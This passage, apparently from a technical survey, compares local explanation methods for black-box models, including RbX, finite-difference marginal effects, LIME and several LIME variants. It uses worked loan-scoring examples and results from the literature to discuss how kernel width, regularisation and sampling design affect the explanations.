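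With several inputs, there are infinitely many directions in which the output might change. RbX chooses among them using context points, a set of representative records such as the training data. It first divides each input by its standard deviation over these records, so that no input dominates the distances merely because of its units. It then queries the black box on every record and keeps those whose outputs are not close to the instance's. The rest of the algorithm works as follows:

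1. For each remaining record, use bisection along the straight line between it and the instance to find a point where the output leaves the permitted range.
2. Take the boundary point nearest to the instance and estimate the gradient there with central differences.
3. Draw a flat surface through that point at right angles to the gradient. Keep the side that contains the instance, which is called a half-space.
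4. Discard all boundary points on or beyond the surface.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the nearest boundary point that is left, until none remain or the number of half-spaces reaches a set limit.

The half-spaces overlap in a region with flat sides, called a polytope. An input's escape distance is how far that input can move from its value at the instance, with the other inputs held fixed, before the point leaves the polytope. If an input doesn't affect the black box's output, its component of every estimated gradient is zero, so all the sides run parallel to that input's axis and its escape distance is infinite. Lemhadri and colleagues call this property sparsity. LIME lacks it, because a linear fit to random perturbations can give a small nonzero coefficient to an input that has no effect.

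The FME has a fixed design, while RbX has an adaptive one because it uses bisection. If the outputs are random, one wrong comparison can send the search into the wrong half of the interval, and plain bisection doesn't repeat earlier comparisons to catch the error. If the output rises and falls several times along the line, bisection may also find a distant crossing and miss a nearer one.

Step 2 uses the same finite differences that failed on the bank's tree, but takes them at the boundary, where a short step can cross the jump. At the instance, a short step usually stays on a flat part. Lemhadri and colleagues also average the gradient over ten slightly shifted copies of the boundary point to smooth out discontinuities. The measured slope across a jump depends on the step size, but this does no harm because only the gradient's direction matters for the half-space.

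### Inputs that matter only together

The clearest argument for the polytope is a toy case, f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 at the instance (0, 0), where outputs between −0.5 and 0.5 count as close. Changing either input alone leaves the output at zero, however large the change. A method that moves one input at a time therefore gives neither input any importance, whether it uses a derivative, a long FME step or a search for the boundary.

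RbX also searches diagonally, since its context points lie in all directions. The nearest points of the boundary are 1 unit away, and one of them is (0.71, 0.71), where the product is 0.5. The gradient there is (0.71, 0.71), so the flat surface is the line x1 + x2 = 1.41. By symmetry, the other three quadrants contribute similar lines, and together the four lines form a diamond that meets each axis at a distance of 1.41. With 500 random context points, Lemhadri and colleagues get four half-spaces and escape distances of about 1.4 for both inputs.

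These distances show that both inputs matter, but escape distances are better read as a relative measure of sensitivity than as advice on how much to change an input. At (1.41, 0), where x1 reaches the edge of the diamond, the output is still exactly zero. The diamond's flat side touches the real boundary on the diagonal, but it also extends to the axis, where the real region has no limit. If both inputs move together, 0.71 each is enough to reach the threshold, while moving each by 1.41 gives a product of 2, four times the threshold.

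An FME can also detect the interaction if the user thinks to move both inputs together. For a step of (0.71, 0.71) from the origin, the FME is 0.5 and takes only two queries to compute. RbX is more useful when the user doesn't know which inputs to combine.

*Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2023) uses boxes instead of general polytopes. Each box gives a range for every input, and the inputs can vary within these ranges without affecting the prediction. This supports "even if" statements, such as "the bank would reject the applicant even if their income were $3,000 higher". A box is easier to read than a polytope but can be a poorer fit. In the toy case, the diamond has an area of 4, while a box centred on the origin that stays within the permitted outputs has an area of at most 2.

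### Credit scoring and synthetic tests

Lemhadri and colleagues tested RbX on home-equity credit records from FICO, a credit-scoring company. They fitted a decision tree with three levels of splits to 1,751 applicants, each with 23 features, and chose one applicant at random to explain. The tree gave this person a 0.191 probability of a "Good" repayment record. They counted all outputs on the same side of 0.5 as close to this one, so they were looking for what would change the classification from "Bad" to "Good".

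No single feature could change the classification. RbX finished after six half-spaces and gave finite escape distances to two features. These were 2.5 points on an external risk estimate, which stood at 61, and 0.58 months since the most recent credit enquiry, which stood at 0. Lemhadri and colleagues take this to mean that both increases together would change the classification. This interpretation is more plausible for a tree than for the toy product, because each split in a tree involves a single feature, so the real boundary has flat sides parallel to the axes. It would still be wrong to tell the applicant that 2.5 more points alone would be enough.

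They compared these results with LIME and with SHAP, which divides the gap between a prediction and a reference prediction among the features. SHAP gave different explanations with two reference records from the same leaf of the tree, even though the tree's predictions for them were identical. The age of the oldest account scored 0 with one and −0.08 with the other. LIME gave its two highest scores to the same two features as RbX, but in 46 of 1,000 repetitions it ranked a feature that the tree never uses above one of the six it uses.

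Moving one feature at a time again found nothing when an ensemble of boosted trees replaced the single tree. The six escape distances reported for RbX were all finite, ranging from 0.17 to 1.11 standard deviations. Their signs are ambiguous because the published formula gives a minus sign when the shorter escape is upwards, but the single-tree example treats a positive 2.5 as an increase. Lemhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble has no clear ground truth, so these results mainly show that RbX returns something where the simpler search does not.

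Their synthetic experiments do have a ground truth, because they generated the outcome from ten features using four formulas, each of which uses only some of the features. For every formula they explained two black boxes, the formula itself and a model that averages the outcomes of the five nearest training points. They gave each method the number of relevant features, had it select that many, and counted how many selections were correct over 1,000 instances.

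RbX recovered the largest share in all eight combinations and was perfect in six. The gradient method and the search along single features struggled most with a formula that has a term of 100·sin(2x1) inside an S-shaped curve. Over large regions, the formula's output is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1, so short steps show no change. RbX moves out to where the output crosses 0.5 and measures the slope there.

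The two imperfect results came from a formula in which x10 determines which other features matter. They are hard to interpret because the paper's list of relevant features doesn't match its definition of the outcome. Under that definition, features 1 to 4 matter when x10 is clearly positive, but the list gives features 5 to 9, though this may only be a misprint.

These experiments are good evidence that RbX finds the inputs that matter, at least for models that use few of them. They do not test whether the distances are right, and in the toy case, where we can check, moving any single input has no effect. Lemhadri and colleagues also do not report how many queries each method used. With their settings, a gradient estimate for 23 features takes 460 queries, so the six half-spaces for the credit applicant took 2,760. The context points took another 1,751, not counting the bisections. This is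 practical for a bank explaining its own model, but it would be expensive for somebody who pays for each query.

### Arbitrary steps and arbitrary thresholds

The FME can give a different answer when the user chooses a different step, and Scholbeck and colleagues agree that the step strongly affects the result. They argue that LIME's explanations also depend on several parameters, and that the effect of choosing a step is much clearer. A patient knows what five more years of age means, but LIME's kernel width has no everyday meaning. In one of their illustrations, the prediction falls as the input changes around the instance, but LIME estimates no effect or a positive one at two of the kernel widths they tried.

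This is a fair reply when one input has a natural unit. It is less convincing for comparing inputs, because the ranking then depends on what change in income one compares with an extra year in the job.

The same objection applies to the output threshold in RbX. Lemhadri and colleagues argue that people find it easier to say which predictions are close than to mark out a region in many interacting inputs. A bank that approves scores above 0.5 already has its threshold, and the applicant on $30,000 needs $10,000 more to reach it. Without such a cut-off, it is much less obvious which threshold to choose. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 lengthens this applicant's step only from $4,970 to $6,810, because the curve is getting steeper. But near the upper plateau, a small change in the threshold has a large effect on the step. An output change of 0.97 requires $21,000 more, one of 0.98 requires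 $25,500 more, and one of 0.99 is impossible.

RbX also requires choices about the inputs. Scaling by standard deviations determines which boundary point is nearest and how the features are ranked. If a feature varies little among the context points, even a modest change in it produces a large standardised distance. Other scales could be defensible, such as one based on the cost or effort of each change to the applicant.

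Both rules can lead to long steps, which may end at inputs unlike anything in the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues show this with a random forest trained on inputs between −5 and 5. With a step of 1, every instance above 4 ends outside that range, and the FMEs there no longer follow the pattern of the others. Their software can leave out steps that end outside the observed range of any feature. In the bike example, this excluded 48 of 731 days for the 5 °C rise, and 117 days when humidity and wind speed changed as well. But the software checks each feature's range separately, so it would accept a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years in the same job if some applicants were 20 and others had been in the same job for 30 years.

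Lemhadri and colleagues instead estimate which combinations of inputs are plausible and set an escape distance to infinity if the route leaves that region. They illustrate this with a model that uses the crime rate and the number of rooms to predict whether homes in a Boston neighbourhood are cheap. For one neighbourhood, raising the crime rate led out of the polytope only through combinations that the data did not contain, so the escape distance was infinite under all but the most lenient plausibility thresholds. This prevents a misleading explanation, but an infinite distance can then mean either that the black box ignores an input or that the input matters only at values the data cannot support. A user who sees only the table of distances cannot tell which.

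## Random sampling with a fixed width: LIME

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, scatters random perturbations over a wide region and uses a weighting function to make the explanation local. By contrast, the FME takes one step of a size the user picks, and RbX finds its distances by searching along lines. Some later variants of LIME replace random sampling with queries chosen by the surrogate's uncertainty or with a search for the decision boundary.

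### The procedure for tables

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out what the software does by default with numerical inputs:

1. Divide the range of each input into four bins that hold equal numbers of training records.
2. For each perturbation, pick one of the four bins at random for every input. Draw a value within that bin from a normal distribution, cut off at the bin's edges, with the mean and variance of the training records there.
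3. Query the black box on every perturbation.
4. Replace each input by 1 if the perturbation falls in the same bin as the instance and by 0 if it does not. Give the perturbation the weight exp(−m/(2ν²)), where m is the number of zeros and ν is the kernel width.
5. Fit a linear model to the ones and zeros by weighted least squares, with a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared coefficients to the error. Report the largest coefficients.

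The software draws 5,000 perturbations by default. The default width is 0.75√n for n inputs. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) consider this too large to be truly local. If users switch the bins off, LIME draws each input from a normal distribution fitted to the training data and bases each perturbation's weight on its ordinary distance from the instance.

LIME uses the kernel width only in step 4, after it has queried the black box on every perturbation. A narrower kernel therefore changes the weight of each perturbation but not its distance from the instance. On a loan form with 20 entries, a perturbation falls in a different bin from the applicant's on an average of 15 entries. Of 5,000 perturbations, only about one matches the applicant's bins on 13 or more entries.

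At the default width, the kernel gives these perturbations similar weights. A perturbation that matches the applicant in every bin gets a weight of 1, and one that matches in none gets 0.41, regardless of the number of inputs. The default explanation is therefore close to an unweighted comparison over the whole range of the data.

### What the bins decide

The bins often affect the explanation more than the width does. Suppose the bank's income bins have edges at $20,000, $40,000 and $60,000, the top bin ends at $80,000, and LIME draws incomes evenly within each bin. On the smooth loan model, the average score is 0.087 in the bin from $20,000 to $40,000 and 0.638 over the other three. LIME's coefficient is the difference, −0.55, so the explanation is that an income between $20,000 and $40,000 lowers the score by 0.55.

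Every applicant in the bin gets the same coefficient. At $40,100 the coefficient becomes +0.55, although the score rises only from 0.49 to 0.51 between $39,900 and $40,100. Garreau and von Luxburg prove more generally that LIME's explanations depend only on which bins the instance falls in, so they are stable inside a bin and can change completely at its edge.

Changing the width makes no difference here. A narrower kernel gives more weight to perturbations in the applicant's income bin, but the average scores inside and outside that bin stay the same. Ignoring the penalty, the width matters only when inputs interact, so it makes no difference for any black box that adds up separate contributions from its inputs.

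Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, tested LIME on such a case. They drew three inputs evenly between −1 and 1 and set the outcome to 1 only if both v1 and v2 exceeded −1/3. When v2 is below that threshold, changing v1 has no effect. They trained a random forest on these data and ran LIME with ten bins per input, but found no clear difference between the importance LIME gave v1 when v2 was below the threshold and when it was above.

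The formulas above show why. If the black box were the exact rule and an instance had v1 above the threshold, LIME's coefficient for v1 at the default width would be 0.25 where v1 matters and 0.24 where it does not. With a width of 0.3 and no penalty, the coefficients would be 0.37 and 0.01, which correctly separates the two cases. But with 5,000 draws and the default penalty, the 0.37 would shrink to about 0.06. Bladen and colleagues conclude that LIME often needs tuning to detect local interactions, and tuning is difficult because users rarely know the true interactions.

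### Why a narrow kernel fails

The shrinkage is easiest to follow with one input and no bins. Suppose incomes in the training data are normally distributed with a mean of $40,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000. LIME draws 5,000 incomes from this distribution to explain the applicant who earns $30,000, for whom the true slope is 0.141. The table gives the slopes to expect at different widths, without a penalty and with the default penalty of 1.

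| Kernel width | In income | Total weight of 5,000 draws | Slope without penalty | Slope with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | $15,000 | 2,769 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| 0.3 | $6,000 | 1,281 | 0.486 | 0.481 |
| 0.1 | $2,000 | 440 | 0.191 | 0.155 |
| 0.05 | $1,000 | 220 | 0.153 | 0.054 |
| 0.01 | $200 | 44 | 0.142 | 0.001 |

As the kernel narrows, the slope approaches the true one if there is no penalty, but falls almost to zero if there is one. The penalty multiplies the slope by S/(S + λ), where λ is the size of the penalty and S is the total weight times the weighted variance of the input. Halving the width cuts the total weight by about half and the variance by three quarters, so S falls eightfold. At a width of $200, S is 0.004, so a penalty of 1 reduces the slope to about 0.4% of its unpenalized value. The slope of 0.155 at $2,000 is good only by luck, because the curvature makes the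 slope too steep, the penalty makes it too shallow, and the two errors roughly cancel.

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, argue that LIME does not need the ridge penalty, because ridge regression is useful for noisy data, whereas the points that LIME fits lie exactly on the black box's surface. This is true for a deterministic black box, but not for one with the random outputs described earlier.

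Removing the penalty is enough with one input but not with many. For an average applicant with twenty standardised inputs and a width of 0.1, the mean weight of a perturbation is about 10⁻²⁰. In practice the nearest one or two perturbations would determine the fit, and that is too few to estimate twenty slopes.

Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) observed the failure on real data in *S-LIME*. They trained a random forest on a wine dataset and ran LIME without bins at several widths. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero because almost all the weight lay on the instance itself. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. For the two wines they plotted, the surrogate explained at most 60 per cent of the variation in the forest's outputs at any width.

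Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, trace LIME's instability on images to the same cause. LIME divides an image into segments and perturbs it by replacing each segment, with probability one half, with a reference such as a black patch. The weight is exp(−m/σ²), where m is now the number of replaced segments and the default σ is 0.25. Authors write the kernel differently, so equal values of σ need not mean equal widths. An image with one segment replaced has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and an image with 10 of its 20 segments replaced has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰.

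Only about two draws in 100,000 replace at most one of the 20 segments, so a run usually contains no perturbation with a weight of even 10⁻⁷. The penalty then pushes the coefficients towards zero, and what remains of them depends on which perturbations were drawn. In one of their examples, two runs of 16,384 draws gave explanations with a Jaccard index below 0.4, where 1 means complete agreement.

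### Drawing from the narrow distribution

Both papers propose drawing perturbations from the narrow distribution and giving them equal weight, instead of drawing widely and weighting afterwards. Tan and colleagues multiply the original sampling distribution by the kernel and rescale the product so that its probabilities sum to 1. For images, this means keeping each segment with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). They prove that this version has the same limit as LIME but needs exponentially fewer draws to approach it when there is a penalty.

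The formula also shows a problem with on-or-off features. At σ = 0.25, the chance of replacing a given segment is about one in nine million, so a run of 16,384 draws on an image with 20 segments would have only a 4 per cent chance of including any altered image. The explanation would be very stable but contain no information. At σ = 1, about five of the 20 segments change in a typical draw, but no choice of σ gives a step smaller than one segment.

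S-LIME avoids this by letting features vary continuously. For images and time series, it fades each segment partway towards the reference. For tables, it adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to each input. Gaudel and colleagues show that if the black box is differentiable at the instance and the surrogate can use all features, the coefficients approach the gradient as σ goes to zero. For our applicant, S-LIME's slope is 0.152 at a width of $1,000 and 0.142 at $200.

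S-LIME also leaves out the ridge penalty, and this omission is necessary. With 5,000 draws at a width of $200, a penalty of 1 would still shrink the slope by two thirds, to 0.047, because the incomes vary very little, even though drawing nearby raises the total weight from 44 to 5,000.

Rounding remains a problem at very short distances. If the bank rounds scores to two decimals, S-LIME's slope at $200 drops to about 0.03, because nearly every perturbation returns 0.02. But at $1,000 the slope is 0.153, almost the same as with exact scores, whereas a two-point slope with a $1,000 step is 0.20. The random draws cross several rounding thresholds, so the errors largely average out. This accuracy requires 5,000 queries instead of two.

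Decision trees and forests remain a problem too. On the bank's tree, the slope for the same applicant rises from 0 (to four decimal places) at a width of $1,000 to 0.08 at $2,000 and 0.47 at $5,000. Gaudel and colleagues call the zero coefficients mathematically consistent but useless. They suggest either using a larger width or replacing the linear surrogate with rules.

Their experiments are consistent with this. For each method, they chose the width with the best average R². On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, they explained a logistic regression that uses a known set of features. S-LIME recovered all of these features and LIME recovered 52 per cent. For a decision tree, S-LIME recovered 66 per cent and LIME 65 per cent. These comparisons are more convincing than the R² values, because R² is easier to raise in a neighbourhood where the black box is nearly linear. Even on R²,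 LIME matched S-LIME for one smooth model, the image classifier VGG16 on handwritten digits, with 0.57 to S-LIME's 0.56.

The best width also varied between instances. It was 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02 for three time series classified by the same neural network. For a logistic regression, though, one width suited every instance. A fixed default is therefore unlikely to work for a complicated black box, even with better sampling.

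LIME's perturbations can also be one-sided, because replacing segments only moves an image towards the reference. With a black reference and half the segments replaced, the perturbed image lies about 0.7 times the original's norm away from it, and Tan and colleagues measured the same distance on ImageNet photographs. They therefore also draw samples from a normal distribution centred on the instance, which covers both sides and makes the explanation independent of the reference.

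### Curved surrogates

Shrestha and colleagues sample nearby points by drawing a random direction and then a random distance whose distribution follows the kernel, a technique called N-ball sampling. They then fit a more flexible surrogate to the outputs. This surrogate is a spline, a continuous function made of straight pieces that meet at points called knots, where the function can bend.

They compared this method with LIME and with LEMON, which uses N-ball sampling and a linear surrogate, on five datasets with three types of black box and six kernel widths. The spline method's average error was 32 per cent lower than LEMON's and 65 per cent lower than LIME's. LEMON's error was 47 per cent lower than LIME's, so a large part of the gain over LIME comes from the sampling and the rest from the spline. For a random forest on the diabetes data at a width of 0.1, the errors were 0.072 for LIME,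 0.036 for LEMON and 0.009 for the spline. For a neural network on the breast cancer data at the default width, however, the spline's error was higher than LEMON's, at 0.287 compared with 0.228.

The comparison with LIME is less fair than the one with LEMON because the test points came from the same distribution as the N-ball perturbations. This matters most at large widths. With 13 standardised inputs and the default width of 2.7, N-ball perturbations lie on average almost ten standard deviations from the instance. LIME draws from the range of the training data, so its surrogate has to extrapolate in this test far beyond the points it was fitted to. There is also a wider dispute about how to choose test points fairly.

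A closer fit also does not guarantee a better explanation. Shrestha and colleagues score a feature by combining the coefficients of all the spline pieces that involve it. A spline fitted to the loan curve would have a knot where the climb begins. The steep piece beyond that knot contributes nothing at $30,000, but its coefficient would still count towards the applicant's explanation. Reporting the slope at the instance and the position of the nearest knot would describe the black box better.

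### Searching for a width and testing its influence

OptiLIME keeps LIME's sampling and automates the choice of width. Visani and colleagues illustrate the method with the curve y = x·sin(x) + 10 for x between 0 and 10. The curve rises to about 12 near x = 2, dips to about 5 near x = 5 and climbs to about 18 near x = 8. They kept 20 random points from the curve, fitted a polynomial of degree five to them and used the polynomial as the black box.

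They then ran LIME at one instance with many widths. For each width they computed R² over the weighted neighbourhood and a stability index, which measures how often repeated runs give statistically equal coefficients. As the width grew, R² tended to fall and stability to rise. The stability result follows from ordinary regression, where slope estimates are more precise when the inputs are more spread out.

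The user sets a target for R², and OptiLIME searches for the largest width that meets it. A width scores R² if R² is below the target R*, and 2R* − R² if it is above, so values equally far above and below the target get the same score. The search tries 20 random widths, then 40 more chosen by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far to pick the next width. With a target of 0.9, the search found a width of about 0.3.

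If each trial used 5,000 queries, the search would need 300,000. Many of these queries are avoidable because LIME's perturbations do not depend on the width. The outputs from one run could be reused for every width, and only the stability check would need fresh draws.

The search works best if R² falls steadily as width increases. Gaudel and colleagues found an exception in the wine data, where their surrogates degenerated at narrow widths instead of fitting better. The ridge penalty and the larger number of inputs probably explain much of the difference. When several widths meet the target, they all get the same score, so the search may not return the largest width. Visani and colleagues call a target of 0.9 reasonable but do not derive it.

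They also applied the method to a model of mortality risk with 79 features. Ageing from 65 to 66 raised one person's predicted risk by 3.56 points, while ageing from 49 to 50 raised another's by 0.79. The search produced a slightly larger width for the older person.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues take a different approach in *BayLIME* (2020). They accept that the width may be wrong and try to make the explanation depend on it less. The user supplies a prior estimate of each coefficient, for example from another explanation method. With one input and equal weights, the final coefficient is

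[λ/(λ + αwn)] · prior estimate + [αwn/(λ + αwn)] · estimate from the queries,

where n is the number of perturbations, w is their weight, α is the precision of the outputs around the linear fit, and λ is the confidence in the prior. Ordinary ridge regression is the special case in which the prior estimate is zero. LIME's penalty therefore amounts to a prior belief that no feature matters, and with a narrow kernel this belief determines the answer.

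Zhao and colleagues measure robustness by drawing pairs of widths at random from a plausible range. For each pair, they divide the distance between the two explanations by the difference between the widths, then take the median over all pairs. In the loan table, the slope changes between widths of 0.05 and 0.01 by 0.053 with the penalty (a ratio of 1.3) and by 0.011 without it (a ratio of 0.3).

Zhao and colleagues report that BayLIME is more robust than LIME by this measure, and also more faithful. But a method can score well on robustness without explaining the model well. At widths below 0.01, LIME would score very well because its slope with the penalty is always close to zero. BayLIME would too when the weights are tiny, because it then returns the prior almost unchanged. With the weights from the last row of the loan table and a penalty of 1, a prior slope of 0.5 would give a final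 slope of 0.498. Whether that improves on LIME's near-zero slope depends on the prior.

### How many draws a guarantee needs

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) provide a guarantee that none of these methods has, that a given number of draws is enough, for what they call probabilistic linear explanations. They convert the inputs to yes-or-no features and draw perturbations in which each feature keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)). Tan and colleagues use the same distribution, but here a larger σ means a more local explanation. LIME's default width for images corresponds to σ = 16 on this scale.

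The surrogate can use at most k features, and its output must equal the black box's at the instance. Besides the ordinary fidelity error over the neighbourhood, Koriche and colleagues measure a relevance error. This is how far the black box's outputs differ from its output at the instance, measured only on perturbations to which the surrogate assigns the same output as to the instance. They prove that the relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the fidelity error. For k = 5, the factor is 32 at σ = 0 and 2.2 at σ = 1.75.

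They varied σ between these two values on four datasets, using neural networks as black boxes and 5,000 draws per explanation. On average, half the features change at σ = 0 and about one in seven at σ = 1.75. The relevance error fell by a factor of about 3 on Adult, a census dataset, and by about 1.7 on datasets of house prices and student grades. COMPAS was the exception; Koriche and colleagues note that its neural network was the least accurate in the study and suggest that it has little local structure to find.

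Some of the improvement is probably automatic. As perturbations become more similar to the instance, the black box is more likely to return the same output for both, which lowers the relevance error even for a poor explanation. The comparison with LIME at the same σ is more informative. At σ = 1, LIME had a higher relevance error on 15 of 16 datasets and tied on the other, although its fidelity error was often lower. LIME does not require its surrogate to match the black box's output exactly at the instance, and the surrogate never did. The test therefore favours methods designed to ensure this match, but failing to reproduce the prediction being explained is still a defect.

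For their exact method, Koriche and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured fidelity error understates the true one by no more than ε if the number of draws is at least

((k + 1)⁴/(4ε²)) · (16 ln(2d) + ln(2/δ)),

where d is the number of yes-or-no features. For k = 5, d = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 2.9 million. Doubling the number of features adds only about 13 per cent, but halving ε quadruples the requirement. In the experiments, the relevance error levelled off at about 1,000 draws on two datasets and 5,000 on the other two.

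The gap is even larger for their faster, approximate method, whose guarantee requires about 10¹¹ draws on Adult with ε = 0.01. The practical figures do not contradict either guarantee, because both guarantees have to cover the worst black box and every permitted explanation at once. But those figures come from only four datasets and cannot replace a guarantee on a new model.

The requirement for the approximate method also grows as the explanation becomes more local, roughly as e^(2σ) for large σ, because features that rarely change give little information about their effects. LIME's slopes vanish for the same reason. The exact method's bound does not depend on σ, but it is slow with many features. With a two-minute limit, it proved its answer optimal for every instance on datasets with up to 69 features, but for only two of 60 instances on datasets with 149 or more.

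### Distance in text

For text, the step size is the number of words or sentences that a perturbation removes. A perturbation can't remove part of a word, so the smallest step is one word, and Gaudel and colleagues accept that S-LIME does not apply to text.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) analyzes LIME without a regularization penalty at the two extremes of kernel width. As the kernel narrows, the coefficients approach leave-one-out scores, which are the output changes from removing one feature at a time. As the kernel widens, they approach Banzhaf values, which average the effect of removing a feature over all possible combinations of the others. The paper finds that common default widths give results close to Banzhaf values.

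Leave-one-out scores and Banzhaf values can be very different. Suppose a document states a fact in two sentences, and a model answers a question correctly if at least one is present. Removing only one sentence doesn't change the answer, so each has a leave-one-out score of zero. Each has a Banzhaf value of 0.5, because the other sentence is missing from half the combinations. As in the toy case of RbX, a method has to change both together to detect their effect.

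Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, apply LIME to answers from large language models. They query the large model once and keep its answer. They remove words or sentences from the prompt and use a smaller open model to calculate how likely the original answer still is. This avoids the noise of generating a new answer for each altered prompt and saves queries to the large model. However, the scores describe how the small model responds to the prompt, and the large model may depend on different parts of it.

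Their distance between two prompts depends on the meaning and position of the words as well as on how many are missing. They set the kernel width to the median distance of the perturbations in the run, so half of them always receive a weight of at least 0.37. This keeps nearly all the weights from falling close to zero, as they can with a narrow kernel in LIME, but the user no longer controls how local the explanation is. If the perturbations remove more text, the kernel becomes wider.

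To test whether longer steps help, Picov and Goru compared leave-one-out with a design called Sparse-K, which alters several sentences at once. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions for which annotators marked the sentences that support the answer. The F1 score, which is 1 when a method picks out exactly the marked sentences, was higher for Sparse-K at every length:

| Sentences in the text | Questions | Leave-one-out | Sparse-K |
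|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 96 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 4–5 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| 6–8 | 99 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 9–11 | 99 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 12 or more | 24 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The Sparse-K scores are somewhat optimistic, because Picov and Goru chose the best settings for each row using the same questions they scored. In the last row, the second-best settings scored 0.48 and the third-best 0.40. The rows for 4 to 11 sentences are more reliable, since their three best settings scored almost the same. The best step length is harder to determine. The paper sets the number of active sentences per perturbation as a multiple of √M, where M is the number of sentences, and the best multiple was 4 in three of the five rows. For texts this short, 4√M is greater than M.

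## Searching for the neighbourhood where the model is nearly linear

LIME users have to choose a kernel width without knowing where the black box is nonlinear. The alternative is to find those regions first and fit the surrogate only where the black box is nearly linear. One can also check how far from the instance a finished explanation still holds.

### Too narrow and too wide

In *Is this the Right Neighborhood?* (2022), Dhurandhar, Ramamurthy and Shanmugam consider black boxes such as deep ReLU networks, which consist of many linear pieces that meet at kinks. They point out that a stable explanation of such a model can still be wrong. A neighbourhood that is too wide covers several pieces, which the surrogate blends, while one that is too narrow makes the regression ill-conditioned, so small errors in the outputs cause large errors in the coefficients.

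Suppose the bank switches to a ReLU network. Its score rises by 0.1 per $20,000 of income up to $32,000, and by 0.9 per $20,000 beyond that. The applicant on $30,000 scores 0.10, and the true slope there is 0.1 per $20,000. The outputs contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. We spread 20 queries evenly within a given radius of the applicant and fit a line by ordinary least squares, without weights or a penalty. The table gives the expected slope and its standard deviation due to noise. The last two columns give the same figures for a line fitted only to queries below the kink at $32,000.

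| Radius | Slope, all queries | Noise in slope | Slope, queries below the kink | Noise in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.10 | 0.388 | 0.10 | 0.388 |
| $1,000 | 0.10 | 0.078 | 0.10 | 0.078 |
| $2,000 | 0.10 | 0.039 | 0.10 | 0.039 |
| $5,000 | 0.27 | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.027 |
| $10,000 | 0.38 | 0.008 | 0.10 | 0.017 |

At a radius of $200, the noise in the slope is almost four times the slope. The condition number, which measures how strongly a regression can amplify errors, is about 3/R² here, where R is the radius in units of $20,000. It rises from 12 at a radius of $10,000 to 30,000 at $200. Ill-conditioning does little harm without noise, rounding or a penalty like LIME's. If the outputs were correct to sixteen digits, the $200 radius would give the right slope.

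At $10,000 the estimate is very precise but almost four times too high. More queries would make it more precise without bringing it closer to 0.1. Koriche and colleagues observe the same limit in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026). Once they have drawn enough samples, the remaining error comes from using a linear model with five coefficients, and further sampling cannot reduce it.

The best radius for a single line is therefore about $2,000, where the neighbourhood just reaches the kink, but we can work this out only because we already know where the kink is.

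### Fitting only the instance's own piece

The last two columns of the table suggest a way to avoid choosing the radius so carefully. We query a wide neighbourhood, fit a piecewise linear model to all the outputs, find the piece that contains the instance, and fit the final line to that piece's points alone. The slope is then right at every radius in the table, and widening the neighbourhood makes it more precise without making it more biased. It can be more precise than the slope of the best single line, because the piece extends much further below the applicant's income than above it, and a symmetric radius that stops at the kink excludes most of the lower side.

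This works if the kink is easy to detect. In our example, an applicant who earns $1,000 more than the income at the kink scores 0.04 above the continuation of the lower line, which is four times the noise. A gentler kink would be harder to detect but would bias the slope less.

Finding the pieces is much harder with several inputs. In *Efficient Algorithms for Multidimensional Segmented Regression*, Diakonikolas, Li and Voloshinov (2020) study the case where the function is linear on each of an unknown set of rectangles and the outputs are noisy. Their algorithm repeatedly merges regions, and they prove that it is efficient in any fixed dimension. Rectangles suit decision trees, but the pieces of a ReLU network can have slanted sides, so approximating one piece may take many small rectangles.

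### Adaptive neighbourhood sampling

Even when we identify the piece correctly, many of the queries fall outside it. At a radius of $10,000, eight of the 20 queries lie above the kink, where they help to locate it but not to estimate the slope. Dhurandhar and his co-authors therefore propose adaptive neighbourhood sampling (ANS), which they prove can need far fewer samples and queries than a naive implementation of their approach.

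A simple scheme for one input shows where such savings can come from. It is an illustration and much cruder than a method for many inputs would have to be:

1. Query nine evenly spaced incomes from $20,000 to $40,000.
2. Fit one line to the lower incomes and another to the higher ones, choosing the split that gives the smallest squared error. The kink is where the lines cross.
3. Spend the other 11 queries near the two ends of the applicant's piece, five at $20,000 and six at $31,000.
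4. Fit the final line to the 16 points on that piece.

In step 2, the noise typically moves the estimated kink by a few hundred dollars, so $31,000 is a fairly safe distance from it. The noise in the final slope is 0.010, compared with 0.017 when all 20 queries are evenly spaced. Reaching 0.010 with even spacing would take about 55 queries. Most of the gain comes from placing queries at the ends of the piece, where they are most informative about the slope. If the last 11 queries fell at random positions on the piece instead, the noise would be 0.014. Placing queries at the ends does, however, require first finding where the piece ends.

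The reduction in queries can be far larger with many inputs. Suppose the applicant's piece is a box that covers 80 per cent of the neighbourhood's range in each of 20 inputs. Only 1.2 per cent of random queries would land in it, so collecting 100 useful points would take about 8,700 queries. A method that has roughly located the box can place nearly all its later queries inside it.

The classical result that adaptive designs barely help with linear problems does not apply here, because it requires a convex class of functions. Functions with one kink do not form a convex class, since the average of two of them usually has two kinks.

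*Is this the Right Neighborhood?* reports that, on real data, its explanations needed significantly fewer samples and queries than competing methods and were faithful and stable across different widths. We would expect this stability if the method finds the right piece, because enlarging the neighbourhood then barely changes the final fit.

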